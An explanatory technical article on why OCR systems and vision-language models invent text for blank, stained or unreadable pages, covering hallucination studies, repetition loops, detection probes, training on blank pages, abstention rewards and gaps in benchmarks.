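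Some models describe an image even when there is none. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage* by asking models about images without supplying them. The questions covered 20 categories of science, medicine, technology and everyday life. An answer counted as a mirage if the model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this in over 60% of cases on average. Adding the kind of instructions that evaluators commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

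They also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images of five kinds, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most frequent results, but the model diagnosed a disease more often overall. Texts about medical images mostly discuss diseases, so a prior learned from such texts could produce this pattern.

When an image is missing, the decoder receives only the question, and nothing in its input contradicts the assumption that a picture exists. When the image is blank, the encoder still turns it into image tokens, which could indicate that there is no writing. Whether the decoder uses that information depends on training. *Mirage* shows that a VLM can produce a detailed visual description from language alone, but the rates it reports therefore do not apply to blank pages.

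The wording of a prompt probably affects both question answering and transcription. Asadi and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately when told to guess without an image than when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. An instruction to transcribe the text in an image likewise implies that there is text. But it gives fewer clues to the content than a question about an X-ray does, so the model has less context for guessing from its language prior.

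### Repetition loops

A decoder can also fail by repeating itself. In the Uruguayan archive, some VLMs transcribed the start of a page correctly and then wrote the same few tokens over and over. Gardella and colleagues noticed that this often happened where a document contained long rows of dots or other repeated punctuation. The page was legible, so missing visual evidence does not explain the repetition.

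The more likely cause is that the decoder depends on its own earlier output. After 50 dots, the most probable next token is another dot. To stop at the right place, the decoder has to track its position in a row where every part looks alike. If it loses its position, each dot it writes makes another dot more probable.

The method of choosing tokens can make the loop permanent. Suppose the probability at every step is 0.9 for another repetition and 0.1 for leaving the loop. A decoder that always picks the most probable token will never leave, while one that samples tokens according to their probabilities will leave after ten steps on average.

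Dividing the logits by a temperature changes these odds. At a temperature of 0.1, the chance of leaving falls to about 3 in 10 billion per step. At 0.8 it is 6%, which gives a 71% chance of leaving within 20 steps. But a higher temperature makes the decoder choose unlikely characters more often in ordinary text. The document model olmOCR 2 therefore starts each page at a low temperature and raises it only when an attempt fails. Nougat, an earlier model from 2023 that converts scientific papers into markup, could also get stuck repeating a sentence.

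Loops can distort average error rates. On a page of 2,000 characters, a loop that adds 20,000 produces an error rate of at least 1,000%. One such page among 175 raises the mean by almost 6 percentage points and barely moves the median. This may account for some of the high means in the archive test, although Gardella and colleagues do not report how much. Lee and colleagues left pages with loops, refusals, text in the wrong script and other failures out of their page-level error rates, so those rates describe only the pages on which a model basically worked. For the small VLM Gemma4-E2B, 255 of 500 Chinese pages remained.

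Repeated text is usually easier to detect than invented text. A program can find repeated strings in the output without checking the image, but the estate agency's paragraph contains nothing unusual to search for.

### Where the prior improves a reading

The same prior that leads a model to write words that aren't on the page also helps it read damaged words correctly. If a worn "harbour" looks slightly more like "harbcur", the image might favour the wrong spelling by 5 to 1, but a prior of 10,000 to 1 for the real word outweighs this. Non-words like "harbcur" are rare on real pages, so the correction is nearly always right.

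The low median error rates of VLMs in the Uruguayan archive are consistent with this benefit, but VLMs also differ from traditional systems in size, image encoders and training images, which could also have lowered the error rates. The customer who reported Engine 3's invented instructions also compared it with the two older engines, which produced none of the inventions on that customer's documents but had significantly worse OCR quality.

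*MonkeyOCRv2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained an image encoder on 113 million document images, includes a more direct test. It compares accuracy on coherent text with accuracy on the same kind of text scrambled. At low resolution, accuracy was higher on the coherent text, which shows that context was making up for lost visual detail. The paper uses this difference to measure how much a recogniser depends on context.

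Liu and colleagues then added a second training task, in which the network had to reconstruct the page's pixels as well as write its text. This nearly halved the difference and improved the reading of scrambled text. A recogniser can therefore become less dependent on the prior by extracting more information from the image.

The prior helps more when a page closely resembles the text the model learned from. It did harm when Surya-OCR wrote English words in Spanish documents. Gardella and colleagues think models are especially prone to inventing names and dates because the surrounding words do little to determine them. In an archive of political persecution, readers are often searching for those names and dates.

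### Detecting unsupported readings inside the network

A VLM's internal activations may contain signs that the image does not support its reading, even when its output contains none. Researchers look for these signs with probes, small classifiers that take activations as input. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a VLM had correctly answered a question about text in an image or video. If the probe predicts an error, the system abstains.

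Their most accurate version on average used a separate probe for each layer of the VLM, applied to that layer's activations averaged over all the answer tokens. The final decision was the majority vote of the five probes that did best on validation data. Accuracy here means abstention accuracy, roughly the share of cases in which the system answers when the VLM is right and abstains when it is wrong.

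| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations, majority vote | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Second VLM trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Average token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 0.427 | 0.504 |

At 0.750, the probes still get about one decision in four wrong. Always abstaining would score roughly 0.57 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since fewer than half its answers were correct, so the probes add information, but less than 0.750 might suggest. Average token probability, the kind of confidence score the TrOCR user calculated, did worse. Instructing the models to say "I don't know" failed because they nearly always answered anyway, much as the archive models wrote words for an unreadable region.

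For three of the four datasets, the best layers were in the middle of the network. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy peaked around layers 15 to 20 and then declined. This suggests that an answer's reliability can be easier to detect from the middle layers than from those near the output.

Yao and colleagues also tested the probes on situations absent from the probes' training data. They covered text with white boxes, added noise to the images, asked about text that did not exist and put a phrase of doubt before the answer. Abstention accuracy averaged 0.825. The result for white boxes, which come closest to blank images, is encouraging, but hiding the text probably makes most answers wrong, so a probe that abstained more often would also score well. To rule this out, the test would need to include blank areas where the VLM correctly reports no text.

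The probes worked less well on datasets they weren't trained on. When Yao and colleagues trained the majority-vote version on one dataset and tested it on the other three, its average accuracy ranged from 0.537 to 0.672. Agreement between sampled answers, which needs no training, did better overall. Probes on the VLM's attention to the image also transferred somewhat better than probes on activations. An archive that uses probes would therefore need labelled examples from its own pages, including unreadable ones.

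Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific signal in *Mirage Probes*. They asked two VLMs questions with and without the image. If a model's two answers agreed and had similar wording, they labelled the answer given with the image as a mirage. This label is only an indirect sign, because a model that used the image could still give the answer it would have guessed without it. Simple probes on the main activations of each layer identified these answers with about 57% to 75% accuracy, depending on the model and dataset.

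A different kind of probe reached up to 98%, but it used the difference between the activations for two matched answers, one a mirage and one not. A program transcribing a single page has no such pair. Ben-Levi and colleagues also found no detectable mirage signal in the image encoder, only in the language model that follows it. Their questions concerned medical images and university subjects, so there are no figures for how well their probes, or those of Yao and colleagues, work on the transcription of whole pages.

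## Training on blank pages and other images without text

Developers can use probes to look for unsupported readings after the network has produced them. They can also act earlier, by adding images without valid text to the training set and labelling them as empty, rejected or uncertain. These negative examples add a term to the training loss for inputs it would otherwise not cover.

Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) report in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* that olmOCR, a document VLM developed by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), hallucinated when given blank pages. A bug had caused the data loader, the part of a training program that passes pages to the network, to skip every blank page. The researchers attribute the hallucinations to the model never having trained on blank pages. They fixed the loader and retrained the model.

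Their explanation agrees with the earlier argument about end-of-sequence tokens. olmOCR's decoder writes a few lines of information about the page, such as its main language, before the text. On a blank page it should presumably stop right after those lines. If the loader skips all blank pages, no training example has the end token in that position.

The overall score on olmOCR-Bench, the team's own benchmark, was 78.5 both before and after the fix, with a margin of 1.1 points either way. The paper doesn't report how often the model invented text for blank pages before or after the fix, so it doesn't show whether the new model stopped doing so. olmOCR also learned from transcriptions written by a larger model, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o invented text for some blank pages, training with the repaired loader would have taught olmOCR to do the same.

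Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report*, generated 5,000 blank pages to train a later document model, varying the resolution, background colour and background texture. The correct output was an empty document for plain-text tasks and an empty list for structured-data tasks.

The training set had about 5 million examples, and 0.1% of them were blank pages. Training went through the data once, with at least 64 examples per step, so the network received a blank page at least once every 16 steps or so. Huang and colleagues state that these pages suppress hallucinations. They compared models with different image resolutions, output formats, rewards and rounds of added data, but they did not compare models trained with and without blank pages. They also don't report a separate result on blank pages. The two projects show that developers consider blank pages worth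 including, but neither measures how much they help.

### From "rubbish" to outliers

The idea is much older than document models. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, used it to make a digit recogniser better at rejecting bad input. A recogniser needs this ability to read whole numbers, because a program that cuts "1993" into digits may cut through a 9 or leave two digits joined, giving the network a picture for which none of its ten answers is right.

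*Image Segmentation and Recognition* (Denker and Burges, 1992) describes as somewhat surprising that a very good recogniser of single characters did not generally make a good basis for reading several characters together. Wrong cuts may help explain this, because accuracy on clean, separate digits is a poor guide to how a network scores half a digit. The next section covers the rejection term in the loss of LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998.

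A classifier trained without negative examples tends to divide all possible images among its classes. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a linear classifier that was trained only on handwritten 0s and 6s and classifies a 9 as a 6. Adding a class for rejected images moves some of those images into the new class, and which ones move depends on the negative examples.

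*Using null samples to shape decision spaces and defend against adversarial attacks*, a Towards Data Science post by the researchers who did the work, describes a convolutional network for MNIST with such a class. They trained it on three kinds of "null" image: uniform noise, mixtures of digits, and digits that a program had cut into tiles and shuffled. The last two kinds contain real pen strokes, so the network cannot reject them just for looking grainy. But the researchers wanted to protect against digits altered to mislead a classifier, and they tested the network on those rather than on images without text.

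Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich extended the idea beyond digits in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). Their method adds a second set of images, the outliers, which belong to none of the classes. For a classifier with K classes, the loss becomes

average over normal images of −ln p(correct class) + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second part is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. For ten digits, its minimum is 2.30. If the network gives one digit 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, it rises to 4.15, so confidence about an outlier costs the network almost 2 points of loss.

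*Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, which found that a digit network gave high probabilities to Devanagari characters, also tested this kind of loss. It used handwritten Latin letters as negative examples and compared the even-split target with adding an extra class for them. Another version also trained the network to produce small activations for the negative examples and large ones for digits. The small activations resemble the weak signal that Kang and colleagues measured on unfamiliar images, except that here the network was explicitly trained to produce them.

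### Choosing a label

An image without text can have several labels, and they require different things of the network:

| Label | Ideal output for a blank image | How a program detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Probability 1 for "no character" | The extra class has the highest probability |
| Uniform distribution | Probability 0.1 for each of ten digits | The highest probability is below a threshold |
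| All outputs off | A value near 0 for every digit | The highest value is below a threshold |
| Empty string | No text before the stop signal | The returned text is empty |

An extra class is the easiest of these methods to use with a character classifier because it needs no threshold. But it puts stains, noise, foreign letters and white paper under a single label, although they have little in common except that they are not digits. The network has to learn features for each of them, and it may still classify an unfamiliar image as a digit if the image matches none of those features.

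The number of negative examples matters because an unfamiliar image may push the network's output towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), which here matches the label frequencies in the training set. If the output reverts to the OCS completely, the network returns the most common label. In MNIST that is "1", with 6,742 training images, so a network with an extra class for negative examples would need more than 6,742 of them to reject the image. With only 100, it would still return "1", with a probability of about 0.11.

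With a uniform target, the network doesn't have to find anything that the negative examples share, because it can reach an even split by responding weakly to all of them, as long as its biases don't favour a class. In the made-up network for "1", "7" and "8", a black image produced probabilities of 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. The slope of the loss for each logit is its probability minus one third, which gives 0.39, −0.13 and −0.25, so one training step lowers the logit for "1" and raises the other two. A program still has to compare the result with a threshold, and an even split doesn't distinguish an empty box from an ambiguous digit.

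The third label requires separate outputs that can all be near 0, so it doesn't work with a softmax. It can also unbalance training by adding more targets of 0. With ten equally common digits, each output has one target of 1 for every nine targets of 0. If a third of the training images are negative examples, the ratio becomes 1 to 14. *Neural networks provide robust character recognition for Newton PDAs* describes a handwriting recogniser in an early handheld computer. When the writing was ambiguous, the network often gave the correct letter almost no probability, and the program then rejected the correct word. Its developers suspected that the excess of zeros was the cause and tried giving them less weight.

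For recognisers that output text, the natural label for a blank page is the empty string. A uniform target at the first step would make an autoregressive decoder start with a random token, and its language prior could then determine the text that follows. With an empty label, the decoder's loss on a blank page is −ln p(end), where p(end) is the probability of stopping at once. If that probability starts at 1 in 7,600, as in the translation model that Shi and colleagues measured, the loss is 8.9 and the first blank pages in training strongly affect the end token's logit. A CTC reader that already gives the blank symbol a probability of 0.95 in each of 50 slices has a loss of only 2.6, because it has learned most of the required behaviour from ordinary lines.

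The output format affects when an autoregressive decoder must choose between text and no text. An empty list in Infinity-Parser2's structured output presumably starts with the same bracket as a full one, so the choice comes after the bracket. A model that has learned to stop in one format might not stop in another, which is a good reason for Huang and colleagues to use empty outputs that fit each task.

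### How far negative examples generalise

Training on one kind of blank image does not necessarily help with another, even if both look equally empty to a person. When every pixel is 0, the training signal for every pixel weight is also 0, so training on a black image can change only the biases and the weights in later layers. Suppose it changes the made-up network's three output biases to −1, 0 and 0.5. All three logits for a black image are then 0, so the network splits its probability evenly.

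The network now responds correctly to black images but is still as wrong about white ones as it was before. On a white image, the pixel weights still give unit A a total of 8.34. The logits are now 15.68, 0 and −7.84, so the probability of "1" is above 0.999999.

Adding white images to the training set would fix this quickly. Every pixel in a white image is 1, so each training step on one moves all 784 of a unit's pixel weights in the same direction. Lowering each of unit A's weights by 0.01 reduces its total for a white image from 8.34 to 0.5. The same change lowers its total for a digit with 100 ink pixels by 1.0, and further training on digits would have to make up for that.

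Real networks are larger and usually rescale their inputs, so black and white images rarely separate this cleanly. The example still explains why varied backgrounds, like those of Infinity-Parser2, are better than 5,000 copies of a white page. But varied colours and textures don't cover a coffee ring, ink showing through from the back of the page or a fold that looks like a line of writing. These marks have edges and widths like those of pen strokes. A network could learn that smooth paper and regular texture mean "no text" and still read a coffee ring as an "O".

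A program can generate any amount of noise to use as negative examples, but a network can learn to reject only the noise's fine grain, which few real pages share. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that when the normal images were complex, training on outliers made by adding noise to them did not teach networks to recognise other kinds of outlier. Varied real images worked better. Nguyen and colleagues likewise kept finding new fooling images after retraining on the old ones, but they were searching for failures deliberately, whereas ordinary scans are not chosen to cause them.

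Negative examples can work very well when they come from the same source as the images the recogniser will later receive, as Mor and Wolf's labelled faulty crops did. The same automatic process produced the crops for training and testing, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle crops from another process.

Developers disagree about the correct output for photographs. The newer training data for olmOCR 2 includes short descriptions of images, so a page that contains only a photograph would have a description as its label. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), defines OCR more strictly. The output should contain all the text, notation and structure visible in the image, and the image must provide evidence for every element of the output. A developer who follows this definition could label a photograph without writing as empty. Training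 on photographs labelled this way might have helped with the picture of a seal for which OCR.space returned an estate agency's advertisement, whereas training on white pages might not have.

By the same definition, an empty label is wrong for an unknown script because it leaves out text that is there. A Devanagari letter is a proper negative example for a ten-digit classifier, and the experiments in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* suggest that training on Latin letters can help such a classifier reject it. But a document model trained to return nothing for Devanagari would learn to skip real writing. A label such as "unreadable text" would distinguish writing the model cannot read from a page without text. Gardella and colleagues asked for such a marker in their prompt and some models still invented words, so a model probably needs training examples that use it.

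### The risk to faint text

A recogniser that has learned to return nothing may do so too often. The risk depends partly on how common blank pages are in training, because an ideal reader combines that frequency with the evidence in the image, just as it does for the spelling of a word. The evidence here is how many times more likely the image is if the page is blank than if it has text. For three invented pages, the combined odds are:

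| Page | Evidence for "blank" | If 1 training page in 1,000 is blank | If 1 in 10 is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean white paper | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 for blank | 110,000 to 1 for blank |
| Stained paper without text | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 for text | 11 to 1 for blank |
| Faint pencil writing | 20 to 1 | 50 to 1 for text | 2 to 1 for blank |

When one training page in 1,000 is blank, about the share in Infinity-Parser2, the network handles clean paper correctly but treats the stains as possible text. When one in 10 is blank, it ignores the stains but also skips the pencil writing. A share of about 2% would narrowly get both right, because the stained page looks only five times emptier than the written one. In a collection of thousands of pages, the network would still get some wrong.

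The share of blank pages in the training data should therefore be close to their share in the collection that the recogniser will read. Examples of faint writing with correct transcriptions also help because they teach the network to find more evidence of text in faint pages. Without them, a network trained on many blank pages could learn that low contrast alone means "no text".

The olmOCR fix offers a little evidence on this risk. Many tests in olmOCR-Bench check that certain phrases appear in the output, so a model that skipped faint text would lose points. After the fix, the score fell from 45.4 to 43.9 for old scans and from 81.4 to 81.2 for long passages in tiny print, but rose from 77.5 to 79.9 for old scans of mathematics. Retraining alone can cause changes of this size, and Poznanski and colleagues conclude that the fix did not affect benchmark scores. Adding blank pages therefore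 did not obviously make the model skip more text, although the old scans may not include much writing faint enough to test this.

### What dataset cleaning removes

Many training sets lose their negative examples before training starts. Poznanski and colleagues do not explain why their loader skipped blank pages, but the mistake is easy to make. In Python, the usual language for training programs, an empty string counts as false, so a check meant to skip pages with missing transcriptions will also skip pages whose transcription is correctly empty, unless the programmer distinguishes the two.

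Developers also remove difficult images deliberately. According to NVIDIA's model card for OCRNet, the CTC reader in the pipeline described earlier, the developers dropped images labelled "*", which commonly marks text that an annotator could not read. If it has that meaning here, the dropped images contained illegible writing, so an empty string would have been the wrong label for them. They could have served as examples of uncertainty, but without them OCRNet learned only from crops that a person had managed to read.

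Automatic labelling can have a similar effect. For Infinity-Parser2, other models transcribed 776,000 pages from the web, and Huang and colleagues discarded labels with low confidence scores. This removes many mistakes but probably also a large part of the faded and stained pages, because models tend to be less confident about those. However, if a labelling model confidently invents text for an empty area, the filter keeps that text and the new model learns it as a correct transcription.

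The same team cleaned one of its test sets this way. To measure text recognition, they cut blocks of text from 1,355 pages and discarded every block with a null annotation, which left 17,148 blocks. A null annotation could mean an empty area, unreadable text or a missing label, so discarding these blocks avoids penalizing models unfairly. But if some of them were empty, the test can no longer measure what the models do with empty blocks.

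### Why benchmarks miss invented text on blank pages

The usual error measures don't work on a blank page. The character error rate divides by the length of the correct text, which is 0. A common similarity score divides the number of edits by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. If the correct text is empty, one stray comma scores 0, and so does a page of invented sentences. If the output is empty too, the formula divides 0 by 0 and the program needs a special rule. The simplest way to avoid these problems is to leave blank pages out of the test set.

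Benchmarks that check separate facts can miss the fault as well. olmOCR-Bench tests for required phrases, reading order, table cells and formulas. Some tests check that a particular phrase, such as a page header, is absent, but nobody can list in advance every sentence a model might invent. A more general test checks for long repetitions and characters from the wrong language, which would catch a repetition loop but not a fluent English paragraph on a blank page. The score in the "Base" category, which appears to hold these general checks, was already 99.8 while the loader was skipping blank pages, and was 98.9 after the fix.

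olmOCR-Bench can therefore show some of the costs of training on blank pages, such as skipped text, but hardly any of the benefit. An unchanged score is what one would expect if the fix worked and harmed nothing else. It is also what one would expect if the model still hallucinated on blank pages.

This gap can influence what developers add to their training data. Huang and colleagues built Infinity-Parser2 in rounds. In each round, they found the pages in a fixed set of benchmarks on which the current model scored worst, then collected more training pages of the same kind. If those benchmarks don't penalise invented text on blank pages, this process will never lead developers to add blank pages. The 5,000 blank pages in their data are listed outside the main tasks, which suggests that someone thought of the problem independently of this process.

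*Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2023) distinguishes an image classifier's ability to reject images of an unknown class from its accuracy on familiar images, corrupted images and images altered by an attacker. A classifier can be accurate on familiar images and still be bad at rejecting unknown ones. Tests on blurred or noisy documents measure accuracy on corrupted images, because the correct output is still text, so they don't show whether a network can reject an image without text.

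*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that penalises invented text directly. It classifies invented sentences as critical errors, and a critical error must lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least 10 points out of 100. In one example, a configuration of Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that was not in the document. Under an older measure, this output and one without the table both scored 98.6. Under the new measure, they scored 58.7 and 100 respectively. The output that scored 100 came from LlamaParse, a product of LlamaIndex, where the benchmark's developers work, but that connection has no bearing on whether the table was in the document.

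ParseBench-2 also includes 100 blank public forms, which test whether a system leaves empty fields empty. Unlike a blank page, a blank form has printed captions, lines and boxes, and the correct output contains the captions without any values. The system can't pass by stopping at once, because it has to write "Date of birth", leave the value out and go on to the next caption. The caption makes an invented date more likely, because in most text a date follows those words.

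A model could therefore learn to return nothing for a blank page and still invent entries for the empty fields of a form, or do the reverse. Training on blank pages teaches a decoder when to stop before producing any text, while a form requires it to recognise many small empty areas on a page full of text. Results on the forms would be useful evidence about the language prior, but they can't replace a test on blank pages, and none of the benchmark's 13 collections consists of blank pages.

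The scoring rules also affect how a system should treat faint entries. A wrong value in a form is a critical error, with a minimum penalty of 10 points, while a missing value with its caption intact is a major error, with a minimum of 5. At these minimums, a system that is less than 50% sure of a faint value loses fewer points on average by leaving it out. A system that learns to do this would invent fewer values but also omit some it could have read correctly.

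The blank forms have little influence on a system's final rank. They count for one eighth of the score for forms, which is one of six equally weighted parts of the overall score. A system that scored zero on all 100 blank forms would lose about 2.1 points out of 100.

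## Loss, output layer and reward

Developers can also change how a recogniser treats blank and unreadable images without adding such images to the training set. They can redesign the output layer, penalise wrong answers more heavily, or make the network rely more on the image and less on its language prior. Some of these changes reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

### LeNet-5's radial units

LeNet-5, the convolutional network from 1998, compares each image with ten fixed prototypes. Its second-to-last layer produces 84 activations, each between −1.7159 and 1.7159. The prototype for a digit is a list of 84 values that LeCun and colleagues set by hand to +1 or −1, so that they form a small picture of the digit, 7 pixels wide and 12 high. The output for digit i is the squared distance between the activations x and the prototype wᵢ:

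yᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − wᵢⱼ)²

The program picks the digit whose unit has the smallest output. These units are called radial because their output depends only on the input's distance from a central point.

LeCun and colleagues chose this design partly because it gives similar prototypes to characters that look alike, such as a capital O and a zero, which helps a later language step correct confusions between them. They also wanted the network to reject images that are not characters. A radial unit indicates a match only in a limited region around its prototype, and they expected untypical images to fall outside all these regions. They contrasted this with sigmoid units, which can respond strongly to inputs at any distance on one side of a boundary.

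Their loss includes a constant that acts as an extra class. For an image of digit d, it is

y_d + ln(e^(−c) + Σᵢ e^(−yᵢ))

where c is a positive constant. Like the cross-entropy, this is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, but the probabilities now cover eleven outcomes. The eleventh is a "rubbish" class for images that show no digit, with the probability

P(rubbish) = e^(−c) / (e^(−c) + Σᵢ e^(−yᵢ))

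Bromley and Denker had trained a network on labelled examples of rubbish, but this constant needs none. This helps because wrongly cut characters are hard to label. For instance, LeCun and colleagues ask whether the right half of a 4 should be labelled a 1 or a non-character.

Without the constant, the radial units would lose their advantage. The squared distance expands to

yᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ² − 2 Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + 84

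The first and last terms are the same for every digit. An ordinary softmax depends only on differences between scores, so these terms would cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the activations as in any other classifier. The constant e^(−c) prevents the cancellation, so the distance itself affects the result.

Suppose the constant c is 40. A clear "7" might be at a squared distance of 5 from its prototype and at least 45 from the others, so its probability is almost 1 with or without the constant. A strange image might be at a squared distance of 80 from the "1" prototype and 90 from each of the other nine. An ordinary softmax gives "1" a probability of 0.9996, because its prototype is closer by 10. With the constant, nearly all the probability goes to the rubbish class.

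The constant also changes what the network learns from real digits. If the strange image were a badly written 1 from the training set, its loss would be 0.0004 with the ordinary softmax and about 40 with the constant. Training with the constant therefore keeps pulling the activations for digits towards their prototypes, even when the right prototype is already the closest.

If a blank image produced activations of 0, its squared distance from every prototype would be 84, and the network in this example would reject it. The weak signal that Kang and colleagues measured on unfamiliar images would therefore lead to rejection. But the biases could move a blank image's activations close to a prototype, and nothing in the loss prevents this. The network compares activations, not pixels, with the prototypes, so it classifies any image that produces the activations of a "7" as a 7.

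LeCun and colleagues measured rejection by counting how many test digits a system had to reject to reduce its error rate to 0.5%. All the test images were digits, so this measure doesn't show how well a system rejects anything else. LeNet-5, which has radial outputs, misread 0.95% of new digits. A network with radial outputs can therefore read accurately, but this figure alone doesn't show whether another output layer would have done better.

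### A payoff for abstaining

Another approach is to train a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, including abstaining. Kang and colleagues set the reward at +1 for the correct class, −4 for any wrong class and 0 for abstaining. For each training image, the network learned to predict the reward for every option, with squared error as the loss. The program then chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

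If a class has probability p of being correct, choosing it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

This expected reward is positive only if p is above 0.8. In general, if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, answering has a positive expected reward when p is above k / (k + 1). A developer who wants a threshold of 0.9 would therefore set k at 9.

With ten equally common classes, a blind guess is correct one time in ten and has an average reward of 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. The optimal constant solution (OCS) for this loss is therefore to predict a reward of −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains. A softmax classifier that reverts to its own OCS still returns the most common class, unless a program applies a threshold.

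The reversion doesn't have to be complete for the network to abstain. A certain and correct prediction has a value of +1. If this value falls linearly towards −3.5, it drops below 0 after 22% of the distance, and the network starts to abstain.

The method would fail if one answer were too common. If a box on a form contains a zero 85% of the time, a blind guess of "0" earns an average of 5 × 0.85 − 4 = 0.25, so a network that reverted completely would return "0" for an empty box. The method would also fail if the network stayed too confident on unfamiliar images. The digit network that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested had average top probabilities above 0.8 even on images without MNIST digits, and at those probabilities answering still has a positive expected payoff.

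Kang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of object photographs and compared it with two alternatives. One was a standard classifier that always chose a class. The other was an "oracle", a classifier with the ideal threshold for this payoff, whose confidence they had corrected using the unfamiliar test images. On familiar images, all three earned similar payoffs. As the images became less familiar, the payoff network abstained more often, and its lead over the standard classifier grew. It earned less than the oracle, but that gap was small by comparison. Kang and colleagues present these results in graphs and do not claim that the method beats the best existing ones.

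The standard classifier is a weak comparison because it could not abstain. A perfect payoff network would make the same decisions as a perfect classifier with a threshold of 0.8, since its prediction for each class is 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A fairer test would compare the payoff network with an ordinary classifier that has a fixed threshold of 0.8 and lacks the correction the oracle received. The results do show that a network can learn cautious behaviour without training on unfamiliar images.

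This payoff suits a single character better than a line of text. If a recogniser is 99% sure of each of 20 characters and errors are independent, the whole line has a 0.82 probability of being correct, just enough to answer. At 98% per character, the probability falls to 0.67, and the recogniser would withhold a line that probably has at most one wrong character. It therefore needs a way to leave out the unreadable part and keep the rest.

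### Training a model to leave out unreadable characters

In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to do this and built KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 questions about damaged identity cards, receipts and similar documents. A program blurred or covered some of the characters in each answer, and several VLMs then checked which characters were still visible.

The model should copy clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise but mark them as unclear, and replace each unrecognisable character with a space. In one example, the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the "t" and "i" are completely hidden, so the correct final answer is "Beau", two spaces and "ful".

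Training had two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first was supervised training on pictures of damaged words, paired with written reasoning about which characters were visible. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each one a reward r. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts each reward into an advantage:

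advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward is a weighted sum of three similarity scores, one each for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. Each score compares that part of the output with the correct version and, as described earlier, equals 1 minus the edit distance (the number of edits) divided by the length of the longer text. Two empty texts score 1.

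Suppose the model fills in the missing letters and reports all of "Beautiful" as clear. Its list of clear characters has three too many, so that part scores 0.67. Its list of unclear characters lacks the "e" and scores 0. The final answer has two letters where there should be spaces and scores 0.78. With the three parts weighted equally, the total is 0.48 of the maximum. A reward based only on the final answer would be 0.78, which penalizes inventing letters much less.

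Under this reward, a guess at a hidden letter never earns anything, even if it matches the original document. The correct output is a space because the image contains no evidence for the letter. Under the abstention payoff of Kang and colleagues, a model that is 99% sure of the hidden "t" would instead earn 0.95 on average by guessing. Losing a predictable "t" hardly matters, but this reward would also stop a model from completing a damaged surname in an archive as a more common one.

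The trained model scored 58.05% on average, compared with 30.21% for GPT-4o and 35.03% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Supervised training alone gave 52.20%, so it probably accounts for most of the improvement. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 22.14%. The results table lists 21.53% for both the 8-billion and 72-billion versions, and their figures are identical in every other column too. One of those rows is probably a mistake, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

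These percentages measure similarity to the expected output, not the share of answers without invented text. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters (22.78%) than on unclear ones (36.13%). It reads ordinary documents well, so its low score may come partly from not sorting characters in the expected way. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the trained model invents text half as often as GPT-4o.

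He and colleagues also tested parts of the reward separately:

| Training | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49.65% | 57.25% | 49.72% |
| Reward for clear characters | 50.64% | 44.15% | 53.34% |
| Reward for final answer | 51.06% | 54.06% | 54.24% |
| All three rewards | 55.45% | 61.34% | 57.35% |

When the reward covered only clear characters, the model scored 13 points lower on unclear ones than it had after supervised training. Reinforcement learning can therefore undo some of the caution a model has learned if the reward doesn't cover it.

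Scores on ordinary text barely changed. On three parts of OCRBench, a general test of text reading, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 181, 181 and 182 points, and the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183.

The questions in KIE-HVQA are about documents that contain text, so these results don't show what the model would do with an empty page. The rule for two empty texts gives some relevant training, because the model learns to leave the list of unclear characters empty for an undamaged word. It could still write text for a blank image.

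### What olmOCR 2's unit tests encourage on an empty page

olmOCR 2, the document model from Ai2, also learned through GRPO, but with a different reward. Poznanski and colleagues had another model recreate 2,186 real pages as web pages, then generated 30,381 tests from their code. The tests are of the same kinds as those in olmOCR-Bench. For each page, olmOCR wrote 28 versions, and the main reward for a version was the share of the page's tests that it passed.

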